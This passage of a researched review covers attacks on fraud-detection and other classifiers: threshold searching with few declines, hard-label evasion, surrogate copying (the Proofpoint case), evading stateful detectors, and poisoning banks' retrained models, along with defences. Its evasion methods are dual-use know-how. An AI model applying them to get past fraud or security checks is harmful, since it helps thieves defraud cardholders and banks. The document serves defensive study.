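### How far the simulation is from a payment system

Lunghi and colleagues balanced their datasets so that half of the payments were fraudulent. They reasoned that the balance does not directly affect the learner, but it does affect the classifier. Carminati and colleagues put fraud at between 0.1% and 1% of typical banking data. Based on the published scores, the simulated forest flagged about 4.3% of genuine payments. At the lower fraud rate, it would catch 82 of the 100 frauds in 100,000 payments and flag roughly 4,300 genuine payments. Most operators would find that unacceptable and raise the threshold, which would let more fraud through and could make a real system easier to pass than the simulated one in this respect.

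The other simplifications mostly help the attacker. The classifier did not change during the 4,000 attempts, whereas a real operator might retrain it halfway through. Undiscovered frauds in the new training data could then help the fraudster, however. The learner received each decision immediately, with no investigator to reverse an approval two days later. The data also had no categories, such as merchant type, for the learner to choose from.

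More importantly, the simulation did not add the fraudster's earlier payments to the history of a card or terminal. In the first row of the table, the system declined about 255 of the first 300 attempts. At a real shop, that many declines would themselves be a sign of fraud, and the aggregated features would reflect them.

Lunghi and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They say FRAUD-RLA is no immediate threat to any real system and would need adapting before use, partly because a fraudster who pays too often would raise an alarm. They intend it as a tool for testing defences.

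### Card testing and claims about AI

Fraudsters probe payment systems on a large scale, but usually only to find out whether card details work. This is called card testing. Visa's *Biannual Threats Report* (2025) describes a form of it called enumeration, in which a program submits many online payments to guess a card's full number, security code or expiry date. The report ranks enumeration among the top threats to the payment system. Digital Transactions (2026), a trade publication, calls it a "reconnaissance stage".

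Card testers use payment results to learn about the card. If a payment fails with one expiry date and passes with the next, the tester has probably found the right date. The tester doesn't need to know how the fraud model weighs amounts or merchants, and may never try to find out. FRAUD-RLA, by contrast, assumes a working card and looks for payments that the model will accept. The two could be combined, since someone who tests thousands of cards also collects thousands of the model's decisions. However, a log of card tests isn't evidence that anyone trained a model on it.

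Operators can also learn from card-testing attacks. Visa (2025) describes a service that identifies accounts compromised by these attacks, so that the issuing banks can secure them before anyone steals money. The service also uses velocity controls, which limit how many payments can arrive in a given time. These controls would hinder any learner that needs thousands of attempts.

Visa reported in its *Spring 2026 Biannual Threats Report* that it blocked 13% more distinct enumeration attacks over six months. That could mean more attacks, better detection or both. Losses from enumeration fell by 16% in the second half of 2025 compared with the same period a year earlier, according to Visa figures cited in Help Net Security's *The new economics of fraud*. Visa has an interest in showing that its defences work, though the fall in losses fits its account.

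In American Banker's *Visa sounds the alarm on AI fraud* (2026), the Visa executive Michael Jabbara says that criminals can now automate and scale up attacks with much less technical skill. This is plausible, but it doesn't establish that fraudsters use self-learning bots, since a script that works through a list of card numbers is automated even if it learns nothing from the responses. Lunghi and colleagues cite research suggesting that most fraudsters don't adapt their first payment with a newly stolen card to its owner's past behaviour.

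Fraudsters may still adapt after a decline. He, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this using real sequences of fraudulent transactions from the payment company Ant International. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the rewards that would explain observed behaviour. Their program scores each possible next payment with a weighted sum of features, some of which combine the system's last response with the fraudster's next action. One such feature records whether the fraudster switched cards but kept the same device after the system rejected a payment as risky. If real fraudsters do this more often than simulated ones, the feature's weight goes up.

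He and colleagues use the resulting policy to generate artificial fraud for training detectors, and report that it works better than earlier methods. This doesn't mean the fraudsters were using reinforcement learning themselves, because a person who changes cards after every decline would leave the same kind of record.

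## How much each response reveals, and how operators reveal less

A declined transaction hurts a fraudster far more than a blocked request hurts someone probing a firewall. A simple search problem shows how much this difference matters.

### Searching for one hidden threshold

Suppose a system passes every input up to some hidden level and blocks everything above it. The sender wants to find which of N = 1,024 positions the level is in. If a blocked probe hurts the sender no more than one that passes, the sender should probe the middle of the possible range each time. Each answer then rules out half of the remaining positions, so ten probes are enough (2¹⁰ = 1,024).

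If the sender is allowed only one decline, starting in the middle is too risky, because a decline there would leave 512 possible positions and no way to choose among them. The sender has to start at the bottom and go up one position at a time until the first decline, which can take 1,023 probes.

The general rule comes from counting. The sender's answers form a string of passes and declines, and every possible position of the threshold has to produce a different string, or the sender could not tell two positions apart. With n probes and at most k declines, success therefore requires

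C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,k) ≥ N,

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n answers are declines. Whenever this condition holds, a search that works exists. For two declines, 44 probes give 1 + 44 + 946 = 991 strings, which is too few, and 45 give 1 + 45 + 990 = 1,036.

| Declines the sender can afford | Probes needed in the worst case |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 11 |
| 4 | 13 |
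| 3 | 19 |
| 2 | 45 |
| 1 | 1,023 |

An operator who suspends accounts after the first or second decline slows this search enormously, but waiting until the fifth barely slows it. A sender allowed five declines needs only one more probe than a sender allowed ten.

In real payment systems, finding the hidden limit is harder than the table suggests because it differs from card to card. But a fraudster rarely needs the exact limit, since any profitable amount below it will do.

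The puzzle also assumes hard labels, and two of those can distinguish only four positions. A score from 0 to 100 can take 101 values, so two scores could in principle distinguish 101² = 10,201 positions, ten times as many as the puzzle has.

### Learning what a classifier weighs

Most classifiers combine many features, and the sender doesn't know which of them matter. Lowd and Meek worked out how much an attacker can achieve against a linear classifier by seeing only whether each input passes or is blocked (*Adversarial Learning*, 2005). A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and blocks the input if the total exceeds a threshold.

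For example, a filter might block any input where 3a + b is more than 12. The sender finds that an input with a = 2 and b = 6 passes, but is blocked when b is raised to 7. The sender then lowers a to 1 and finds that b can go up to 9. Lowering a by one let b rise by three, so the sender has learned that a has three times the weight of b, without seeing a score.

Lowd and Meek's attacker has an ideal input, such as the spam email with the best sales pitch, and every change makes it less useful. The attacker wants the version that passes with the smallest loss of usefulness. If the features can take any numerical value, the attacker can get as close to that minimum loss as desired, with a number of probes that grows polynomially (no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem).

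Yes-or-no features, such as whether an email contains a particular word, are harder. Lowd and Meek proved that deciding whether a feature can ever affect the result is NP-complete, so no known fast method works in every case. Yet if every change counts equally, the attacker can still find a version that passes with at most twice the minimum number of changes. An attacker can therefore get past a classifier without knowing much of how it works.

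Lowd and Meek tested this on two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The simulated attacker added or removed English words and saw only which emails the filter blocked. In more than half of the successful runs, the result needed at most 17% more changes than the minimum, and the worst needed 50% more. But even the easiest combination of filter and word list took a median of about 9,000 probes, and the hardest took 261,000. These medians exclude the 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other in which the attacker never found a first word that changed the filter's answer. Lowd and Meek note that an attacker who knew more about email could succeed with far fewer probes.

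The result applies to linear classifiers, which include logistic regression and the anomaly scoring of the CRS but not random forests. The CRS differs in that its points are public and a sender cannot simply switch a rule off. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* extends the result to a wider class, in which either the blocked inputs or the passing ones form a region without dents or holes, and the attacker it describes doesn't need to map the boundary first.

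Lowd and Meek assume that the attacker can submit any combination of feature values, and acknowledge that this is an idealisation. A payer cannot do this with aggregated features. They also count only the changes in the final email against the attacker, and ignore the thousands of blocked probes that led to it. That may be reasonable for a spammer with a test account, but not for someone whose probes use up stolen cards.

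### Counting the probes that get flagged

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, put a price on those probes. They distinguish the queries that a system flags as bad from the rest, because a flagged query can cost the sender an account. The attacker's total cost is

cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged,

where Q_total is the number of all queries, c₀ the ordinary cost of one, Q_flagged the number that the system flags and c_flagged the extra cost of each of those.

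For the searches in the table above, the formula gives the two-decline search the lowest total once a decline adds 26 times as much as an ordinary probe, and the one-decline search the lowest total from 978 times. Both figures assume that each search uses its full allowance of declines. Debenedetti and colleagues guess from the published rules of Facebook and Twitter that a flagged post counts 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one. At that ratio, a sender would do best to use the one-decline search, approaching the threshold one step at a time.

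The paper's title refers to a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall when you have only a few eggs to break. Here, a decline corresponds to a broken egg. Repeatedly halving the range gives the sender about two bits of information per flagged query, because roughly half the queries are flagged. Moving up in small steps from the safe side finds the threshold with a single flagged query, but takes many more ordinary ones.

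Debenedetti and colleagues found that when existing attacks were run on image classifiers, the target flagged at least half of the attacks' queries. They then replaced the halving steps with more cautious ones, which cut the flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. One family of attacks then needed only two to three and a half times as many ordinary queries. For another, the total number of queries rose 350 to 1,400 times, and the researchers doubt that this would be worthwhile against a real system.

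They also attacked a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 pictures. The cautious version of the attack typically needed 311 queries, of which the detector flagged 79, while the original needed 225, of which it flagged 172. If a platform restricted an account after seven violations, as Meta's policy did, the cautious attacker would use up about 12 accounts and the other about 25. These account numbers are calculated, since the detector's customers are supposed to send it such images and nobody lost an account in the test. They suggest that limits on flagged queries protect a system, but that an attacker who can open about a dozen accounts can still evade it.

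For payments, the formula's "ordinary cost" can be a gain, because a probe that passes on a stolen card is itself a successful fraud, even if a small one. Attackers therefore have even more reason to be cautious than in the image experiments. With web requests, an attacker loses almost nothing whether a request passes or not, unless the operator attaches some consequence to a block.

### The Proofpoint case

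Some systems give outsiders much more than a decision. The security company Proofpoint's Email Protection product wrote spam scores into email headers, the technical information that most readers never open. *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, the code Pearce and Landers (2019) published from their security conference talk, used collections of scored emails to train a surrogate of Proofpoint's scoring model.

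The flaw is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) describes how an attacker could study the copy and then write emails that get better scores from the real filter. Accounts differ on how much this achieved. AVID (2023), a database of vulnerabilities in AI systems, records that the researchers' malicious emails went undetected. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rates the severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10. The company says the copied score was an interim result that the product didn't use directly to block spam, and that the scoring engine wasn't used to detect viruses or malware. It also says most customers had a newer engine as well, which updates itself continuously and separately for each recipient.

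Proofpoint, which has an obvious interest in making the flaw look small, disputes what an attacker could do with the copy but not that the scores made copying possible. The company advised customers to reject mail to nonexistent addresses, so that other systems would not return it to the sender with the score attached. It also let customers leave the score out.

Proofpoint said that leaving out the header would not weaken the filter, though customers used it to see scores in their other systems. The scores were useful to the operators' own staff, but strangers could collect them too. An operator who wants to know what its system reveals should therefore check everything the system sends out, including error messages and automatic replies.

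### Hiding scores and reasons

Tools such as WAF-A-MoLE use the score to identify blocked requests that nearly got through. Hiding the score removes that guidance, but recent experiments show that a determined attacker can do a lot without it.

*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker that saw only "benign" or "malicious" from seven detectors of Android malware. On average, 78.8% of its samples evaded detection. The attacker first practised on a surrogate model, trained on different data, to which it had full access. There it learned a general policy for choosing which harmless code to add and when to query the target. The policy's success rate against the real target was 82% higher, in relative terms, than that of samples finished on the surrogate. Hiding the target's score can't prevent this practice, because the scores come from the attacker's own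 model.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems*, report an even higher figure. Their reinforcement learner evaded six detectors of malicious network traffic more than 96.65% of the time, with no feedback from the target except whether traffic got through. These detectors use the size and timing of packets, not their contents, so the result doesn't carry over directly to firewalls that inspect requests. Malware writers can also add harmless code almost without limit, whereas a person with a stolen card can change only a few features of a payment.

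Hiding reasons hurts honest people more than hiding scores does. Few shoppers would know what to do with a score of 71, but a shopper whose payment failed because they mistyped their postcode could correct it if the shop told them. One compromise is to show a reference number that support staff can look up. Honest customers can then get help from a person, while someone running thousands of automated probes would have to call support about each one to learn the reason.

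### Uniform and delayed answers

An operator can show the same message for every refusal. If a shop shows "payment failed" for a wrong expiry date, an empty account and suspected fraud, card testers can't tell whether they guessed the date wrong or set off the fraud model. A customer who mistyped the date can't tell what went wrong either, and may buy elsewhere.

The operator cannot make a refusal look like an approval for long, because the goods do not arrive or the web page does not load. Liu and colleagues' detectors drop malicious traffic without replying, and the attacker treats the missing reply as a refusal. A uniform message helps by hiding which check the input failed, but the attacker still learns the hard label.

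There seems to be no published test of delayed answers, but the threshold puzzle shows how they could force a sender to choose between a slow search and a conspicuous one. A sender who halves the range with each probe has to wait for each answer before choosing the next, so if every answer takes a day, the search takes ten days. To finish in two days, the sender would have to send 31 probes at once, wait for the answers, and then send another 31. To finish in one day, the sender would have to try all 1,023 levels at once, and about half of them would be declines.

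Operators can delay a response only where customers tolerate the wait. A shop that ships headphones can hold the parcel for a few hours, and the buyer probably won't notice. A shop that sells downloads can't do this because buyers expect them immediately, and a firewall has to answer within a fraction of a second.

### Randomised thresholds

Randomness can spoil an attacker's search, because a single misleading answer sends it into the wrong half of the range, but it can also help the attacker. Suppose an operator replaces a fixed threshold, which blocks every payment scoring 75 or more, with one drawn uniformly at random between 70 and 80 for each payment. A fraudulent payment that scores 78 was always blocked before, but now passes 20% of the time. If the attacker can submit it ten times, the chance that at least one attempt passes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

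Repetition also removes much of the confusion. By sending the same input 100 times, the sender can estimate how often it passes to within about ten percentage points. This is trivial with web requests but a serious burden if each decline uses up a card. Lowd and Meek left open the question of when their method would work against a classifier with noisy answers.

An operator can avoid giving repeated chances by drawing the threshold once for each card or account and keeping it secret. The same payment on the same card then always gets the same answer, and the sender has to use another card to get a new draw. If Proofpoint's newer engine works as described, it has a similar advantage, because an answer about one recipient's mail reveals less about another's. Its frequent updates should also make old answers out of date, although a sender may learn something by comparing answers from before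 and after an update.

Randomness also hurts honest customers. In the example, a genuine payment that scores 72 used to pass every time, and the system now blocks it 20% of the time. Two customers who do the same thing can get different results, and nobody can give the blocked customer a reason related to the purchase. It would probably be fairer to use a random draw only to decide which borderline payments get an extra check, such as 3D Secure, but that check also annoys some customers.

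### Rate limits across linked identities

In the puzzle, a sender limited to 20 probes and two declines can distinguish at most 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 of the 1,024 positions, so they can't be sure of finding the threshold. If the sender has five accounts and the operator counts each one separately, they get 100 probes and ten declines, which is more than enough. How well the limit works therefore depends on how well the operator can link accounts that belong to the same sender.

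Many research proposals share this weakness. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) points out that some defences assume that the operator can trace queries to one actor through an account or an internet address, and that different actors hardly cooperate. Payment companies can also link activity in other ways, since several cards may be used with the same device, delivery address or merchant terminal. With a firewall, there is often little besides the source address to link requests by.

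Operators that link activity too broadly penalize unrelated users. An office or a university can put thousands of people behind one internet address, and Liu and colleagues give this as one reason detection systems usually drop the bad traffic instead of blocking the whole address. In payments, a family may share a device, and if a teenager's friend uses a stolen card on it, the parents could be stopped from paying. Operators can reduce this harm by responding to weak links with a delay or an extra check and blocking only when the link is strong.

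A limit on all activity would restrict honest businesses that make hundreds of payments a day, so many operators will prefer to limit only declines. But the cautious attackers that Debenedetti and colleagues describe make more requests that pass so that fewer are declined, and a limit on declines alone would favour them. The operator also needs a more generous limit on total activity, with someone to grant exceptions to large customers.

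### Detecting sequences of similar queries

Another defence, which researchers call stateful detection, compares queries with one another. A sender searching for a way past a classifier usually sends many slightly different versions of the same input. The operator can therefore store a short fingerprint of every recent query, compare each new fingerprint with the stored ones and act when two are too similar.

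*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) compares four such systems. Two keep a separate store of queries for each account, so a sender can avoid detection by spreading queries across many accounts. The other two, Blacklight and PIHA, prevent this by comparing each query with those of all users. Blacklight stopped every ordinary attack it was tested against. It clears its store about once a day, and its developers calculated that an attacker who waited for each clearing would need about three years to complete the fastest attack.

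These defences failed against attackers who adapted to them. Feng and colleagues improved six common attacks, and the best of them went from a success rate near 0% to almost 100% against each of the four systems. One reason is that when a detector rejects a query, it also reveals that it found the query suspicious, which gives the sender more information to learn from. The researchers tried several modified versions of the defences, and the success rates stayed high. An operator could record the suspicion without acting on it immediately, but the sender would then get the ordinary answer to the query.

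Loosening the similarity threshold, so that less similar queries count as related, catches more attackers but also more honest users who happen to send similar queries. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on how many attacks a broad class of these systems can detect at a given false positive rate.

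Results for malware were more encouraging. In *MalProtect* (2023), an attack that got past unprotected detectors more than 70% of the time on average succeeded more than 60% of the time in most cases against earlier stateful defences, but at most about 18% of the time against the MalProtect system. This result covers only one kind of attack, and Blacklight also looked excellent until somebody designed an attack for it. *The Adaptive Arms Race* argues that researchers can measure such a defence reliably only with an attacker that adapts properly.

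The defence was still in development in June 2026. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, found another weakness in Blacklight and proposed a two-stage detector. The first stage collects similar queries, using secret random choices so that an attacker can't predict which ones will count as similar. The second tracks how the model's scores change over time. This is meant to distinguish attacks, in which each query depends on the model's earlier answers, from queries that are similar for other reasons, such as consecutive frames from a security camera. The operator can use these scores even if the sender never sees them.

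Lee and colleagues report that their system detected every attack sequence in a mixed test, with a false positive rate of 0.06. The best existing system detected 97% of them, with a false positive rate of 0.42. Lee and colleagues' system also withstood the adaptive method of Feng and colleagues. However, these are the developers' own tests on image classifiers, and no independent group seems to have attacked the system yet. A false positive rate of 0.06 is also high when attacks are rare. If one in a thousand sequences came from an attacker, the operator would get about 60 false alarms for each attack detected.

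Payments and web requests may suit the method less well than images do. Different people almost never take nearly identical photographs, but thousands of customers pay the same €9.99 for the same subscription, and every visitor who logs in to a website sends almost the same form. Attacks that use only an image classifier's decision can also need tens of thousands of similar queries, so a detector has many to compare. Qu and colleagues' successful searches against ModSecurity took about ten queries, and an attacker with a private copy of the firewall may send just one. A detector for firewalls would probably have to look for sequences of blocked requests from linked senders, which would make it similar to a rate limit.

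### The duty to explain a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what operators in the European Union can keep secret. It gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The leading case on what this means is *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided on 27 February 2025.

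The case began when a customer in Austria was refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that the company had neither explained the logic of the assessment nor given sufficient reasons why it couldn't. The Court of Justice of the European Union then ruled that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* quotes a passage requiring the explanation to be concise, intelligible and easily accessible.

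Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* summarises the ruling as requiring an explanation instead of disclosure of the algorithm. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that a company that believes the information contains a trade secret must submit the matter to the authority or court, which then balances the interests on both sides.

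It is uncertain how far this applies to fraud checks, because the ruling concerned credit scoring. The right covers decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. A bank's decision to close an account because of a fraud score could well meet that test. Declining a single purchase of headphones may not, particularly if the customer can pay another way, and blocking a web request will rarely come close to meeting it.

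Where the duty does apply, its conflict with secrecy is limited. The right belongs to the person whose data the company processed, so the cardholder can ask for an explanation but the thief who used the card cannot. The company can check who is asking, and it normally has a month to answer. At one answer a month, an attacker would need more than 80 years to match the first 1,000 attempts in the FRAUD-RLA experiment. Fraudsters who use their own names, or recruit other people to open accounts, could pool their explanations, but they would still get them slowly and would have to reveal their identities.

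The content of the explanation matters more. A bank can tell a customer that it compared the payment with the card's usual amounts and places and found it far from both. This explains the principle and the data used, so an honest customer can dispute the decision if the history is wrong. If the bank adds that any amount up to €150 would have passed, it reveals the threshold, which the sender in the threshold puzzle needed at least ten probes to find.

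## Fraud models retrained on payments they approved

Hiding scores and limiting declines slows a fraudster, but the payments that pass can still enter the operator's training data. If nobody has reported a fraudulent payment before retraining, the new model is trained on it as a genuine payment and may be slightly more likely to approve similar ones.

### How a payment gets its label

An operator trains its fraud model on past payments labelled "genuine" or "fraud", and the label depends partly on whether the system approved the payment. If the system declined it, the sale never happened and the cardholder has nothing to dispute, so the operator usually never learns whether the decline was right. If the system approved it, the operator treats it as genuine until someone reports it as fraud.

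Investigators check only some of the alerts, and a model trained on their verdicts alone would learn little about the frauds the system missed. The operator depends on customers to report those, but *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) points out that some customers rarely read their statements.

Chargebacks arrive late, so a model trained on them is always behind the newest kinds of fraud, as *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (2018) explains.

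Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, measured the delay in blocking compromised cards in a real card system. Only 1% of the cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day. Most were blocked within a week to ten days, but some cardholders reported frauds weeks later. These figures exclude frauds that nobody noticed, so they somewhat understate the delay.

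Later payments on a card may help operators find some wrong labels sooner. In the same data, about 70% of the cards had at least three more payments within a day of the first fraud, and fraudsters often use a card several times in quick succession. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model that uses the payments before and after a suspicious one, and it did better than a similar model that did not use the later payments. An operator could run such a model over approved payments before training on them.

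Card networks also send early warnings. Stripe lists fraud reports from Visa and Mastercard among the data that help it identify fraudulent payments before a formal dispute. These reports shorten the wait, but someone still has to notice the fraud first.

### Eighty missed frauds in a million payments

Suppose an operator retrains a fraud model on 1,000,000 payments, of which 2,000 were fraudulent. The system caught 1,800 of the fraudulent payments and approved the other 200. Cardholders reported 120 of those 200 before the retraining, so the remaining 80 go into the training data labelled as genuine.

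The 80 wrong labels are negligible next to 998,000 genuine payments (about 0.008%), so a check of the model's overall accuracy would not reveal them. But the frauds that passed probably resemble one another, because the system would have caught them if they had looked like the other 1,800. Suppose all 80 are gift-card purchases of a certain size, made at night on recently issued cards, and only 120 genuine payments fit that description. The training data then contain 200 payments of this kind labelled genuine, 40% of which are frauds.

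How much this matters depends on whether the 120 reported frauds are payments of the same kind. If they are, there are 320 such payments, of which 200 (62.5%) are frauds but only 120 (37.5%) are labeled as fraud. A model that blocks payments when it estimates the chance of fraud at more than half would block these if it were trained on correct labels, but it approves them when trained on the existing ones. If the reported frauds are of a different kind, none of these payments are labeled as fraud.

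The 1,800 frauds that the system caught are also a problem, because most have no confirmed outcome if it declined them. If the operator leaves them out of the training data, the new model has only 200 frauds to learn from, two in five of them labelled as genuine. The operator can instead keep them and accept the old model's verdicts, but then the honest customers it turned away are labelled as fraud too, and the new model will learn those mistakes.

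Lunghi and colleagues see the large number of payments as a safeguard against poisoning. The example suggests that it protects the model's general behaviour better than its behaviour on types of payment that genuine customers rarely make. The attacker still has to find such a type and keep getting frauds of that type approved without anyone reporting them. The effect also depends on the type of model. A large set of decision trees can learn a special rule for 320 payments, while a logistic regression would hardly change because it has only one weight per feature.

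### Approving some risky payments on purpose

An operator that trains only on approved payments also never learns whether the payments it declined were fraudulent. If a model starts declining every large order to a new address, the operator sees no further outcomes for such orders, so later data can't show that most of those customers were honest.

Some operators therefore approve a small random share of risky payments to see which turn out to be fraudulent. Manapat, who worked at Stripe, described this in a 2015 talk, *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*. In his design, the system converts each payment's score into a probability of approval, then approves the payment with that probability. The probability falls as the score rises, so the most obvious frauds almost never get through. The system logs the score, the probability, the decision it would normally have made and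 the decision it made.

The logged probability lets the operator correct for the payments it didn't approve. A payment that had a probability p of approval stands for 1/p similar payments. Suppose 1,000 payments score above the blocking threshold and the operator approves each with a probability of 5%. About 50 pass, and 20 of those are fraudulent. Each approved payment stands for 20, so the operator estimates that the 1,000 included 400 frauds and 600 genuine purchases, which means the threshold is blocking more genuine purchases than frauds. The operator has to let 20 frauds through to get this estimate, and it is still rough, because with a sample of 50, the true share of fraud could plausibly be from 28% to 54%.

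Manapat says this randomness produces unbiased training data. In another Stripe talk, *Train, Evaluate, Repeat* (2018), Senthil Nathan also describes it as a source of training data. Neither talk can show whether Stripe still does this. The data are unbiased only if the outcomes are recorded correctly, and a randomly approved fraudulent payment can go unreported like any other.

Random approval occasionally lets through a prober's payment that would normally be blocked, much as a randomised threshold does. If 5% of such payments are approved, someone who tries one on each of 20 different stolen cards has a 64% chance that at least one passes, but would probably use up around 19 cards, so it's a poor way to steal. A random approval may even mislead the fraudster, who can't tell it from an ordinary one and may train a surrogate model on it.

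The effect on the operator's own training could be worse. If a randomly approved fraud goes unreported, it enters the data as genuine with a weight of 20. Four such frauds would count as much as all 80 missed frauds in the earlier example. Operators can limit the damage by capping the weights or by limiting random approvals to small payments. Because random approvals are relatively few, operators could also have someone contact the cardholder after each one.

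### A simulated attack on a bank that retrains

In *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (2023), Paladini, Monti and colleagues tested what an attacker could do with a model that learns from the payments it approves. They believed theirs was the first study of poisoning in fraud detection. It builds on work on surrogates by Carminati and colleagues, from the same research group.

The target's data contained about 476,000 transfers by customers of an Italian bank in 2014 and 2015, including 627 real frauds and about 4,200 artificial ones. The simulated attacker had separate data on the same bank's transfers from 2012 and 2013. The researchers trained six detectors and retrained them weekly or every two weeks. In each run, the attacker had 30 victims and up to two months. The researchers averaged the results of three runs.

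The attack repeats one cycle:

1. The attacker watches a victim's transfers and writes fraudulent ones that fit the victim's habits.
2. A surrogate model screens them, and the attacker submits only those it accepts.
3. If the bank's detector also accepts a transfer, the bank stores it as genuine. If the detector flags one, the bank puts the account on hold and the attacker gets nothing more from that victim.
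4. After the bank has retrained, the attacker tries to take more from the remaining victims.

The surrogate rejected about nine in ten of the planned frauds. The bank's detector then accepted 49% to 83% of the frauds submitted in the runs where the attacker knew nothing about it. The table gives the results with retraining every two weeks. The ranges cover three strategies, from cautious to greedy.

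| Detector | Victims for whom it caught a fraud, attacker with no knowledge | Stolen, no knowledge | Stolen, full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 87–91% | €42,000–65,000 | €265,000–347,000 |
| Active learning (random forest plus anomaly detector) | 83–88% | €47,000–63,000 | €213,000–328,000 |
| XGBoost | 71–72% | €147,000–265,000 | €363,000–468,000 |
| Logistic regression | 58–70% | €231,000–300,000 | €362,000–871,000 |
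| Neural network | 54–62% | €218,000–309,000 | €461,000–555,000 |
| Support vector machine (a straight boundary between the classes) | 57–67% | €187,000–350,000 | €836,000–1,029,000 |

Attackers with no knowledge of the system stole between €41,995 and €349,876. An attacker with full knowledge used an exact copy of the detector as the surrogate, so the bank never caught any of the fraud, and the largest theft reached €1,029,231. Attackers who knew only the detector's features and retraining schedule gained no consistent benefit.

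The two detectors that used a random forest lost the least when the attacker had no knowledge. They caught at least one fraud against most victims, but usually not the first. The forest's median detection time was 10 to 16 days after the attack began, by which time some victims had lost money.

### How much the retraining contributed

Retraining weekly and retraining every two weeks mostly gave similar results. The main exception was the neural network against an attacker with full knowledge. Its losses were between €728,843 and €913,697 with weekly retraining, almost twice as much as with retraining every two weeks.

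Paladini and colleagues attribute the growing thefts to poisoning. An attacker without full knowledge increased the amount stolen by an average of 21% to 128% a week, depending on the detector and strategy. But they did not run the attack against a model that was never retrained, so it's hard to tell how much of the growth came from changes to the model.

The victims' payment histories are another possible explanation. Once the bank has accepted a fraudulent transfer of €800, it counts as part of the customer's normal behaviour. The aggregated features for the next transfer of, say, €1,200 then look less unusual, even if the model hasn't changed. The attacker also planned to steal larger amounts over time, and would have tried to do so against a model that was never retrained.

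The small number of poisoned payments gives some reason to take this explanation seriously. The published poisoning rates imply that an attacker without full knowledge got only about 55 to 115 fraudulent transfers into a dataset of nearly 476,000. That should barely change a logistic regression, yet the logistic regression was among the detectors whose performance fell the most. The small effect of the retraining schedule is also some evidence for this explanation, though it could also mean that retraining every two weeks is already often enough for the attacker.

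The cause makes no difference to the customer, but it affects which repair the bank needs. If the main problem is a corrupted account history, cleaning the training data would do little, and the bank would also need to keep recent, unconfirmed transfers out of the aggregated features or give them less weight. Running the same attack against a frozen model would show which of these repairs is more urgent.

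### Artificial frauds with correct labels

Paladini and colleagues also tested a countermeasure, a variant of adversarial training designed for bank transfers. It relies on the fact that a thief can imitate the size and timing of a victim's transfers but has to send the money to a different account, usually from a different connection.

Before each retraining, the bank creates artificial frauds by taking genuine transfers at random, keeping their amounts and times, and replacing details such as the recipient and the connection. It computes their aggregated features and runs them through the current detector. The bank puts the ones the detector accepts into the training data in place of the original transfers, labels them as fraud and retrains the detector.

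The next table covers the same attacks with the countermeasure in place.

| Detector | Stolen, no knowledge | Stolen, full knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | €0–7,000 | €65,000–127,000 |
| Active learning | €32,000–61,000 | €170,000–241,000 |
| XGBoost | €0–3,000 | €76,000–146,000 |
| Logistic regression | €29,000–124,000 | €231,000–361,000 |
| Neural network | €39,000–152,000 | €227,000–378,000 |
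| Support vector machine | €21,000–31,000 | €162,000–308,000 |

According to the paper's introduction, the countermeasure cut losses by 31.89% to 95.55% when the attacker had limited knowledge and the attack was not stopped completely. However, the detailed results list 31.89% as an increase, which occurred with active learning and the cautious strategy. For the other five detectors, losses fell by 44.75% to 100%. An attacker with full knowledge still went almost entirely undetected but stole 18.12% to 84.26% less, because fewer profitable transfers could pass.

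The countermeasure also raised false positives by 13.37% to 82.72% in relative terms, depending on the detector. A bank that wrongly flagged 5,000 of every 100,000 genuine transfers before would flag between about 5,700 and 9,100 afterwards. Each false positive may delay a payment or require a call to the customer, so a bank using a neural network or logistic regression might do better to change its model before adopting the countermeasure. XGBoost needed the fewest artificial frauds and stopped nearly every attack by an outsider without full knowledge.

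Most of the benefit came from catching the first attempt. Against a partly informed, greedy attacker, total losses with the support vector machine fell by 68%, but the weekly growth of the thefts roughly tripled. After one fraudulent transfer was accepted, the detector still had trouble catching later ones. Paladini and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest generating more realistic examples of follow-up frauds.

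Two existing defences did much worse than the new countermeasure. Searching the training data for unusual payments brought no consistent benefit, because the attacker had designed the frauds to look normal. A standard form of adversarial training from image research increased the neural network's losses to an attacker with no knowledge by 13% on average, whereas the new countermeasure cut the same losses by 57%.

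The countermeasure may be weaker against a thief who hijacks a transfer from the victim's own device. The real fraud would then come from the victim's connection, so the artificial frauds, which mostly come from other connections, would resemble it less. The researchers left this case out for simplicity.

### Whether real thieves could do this

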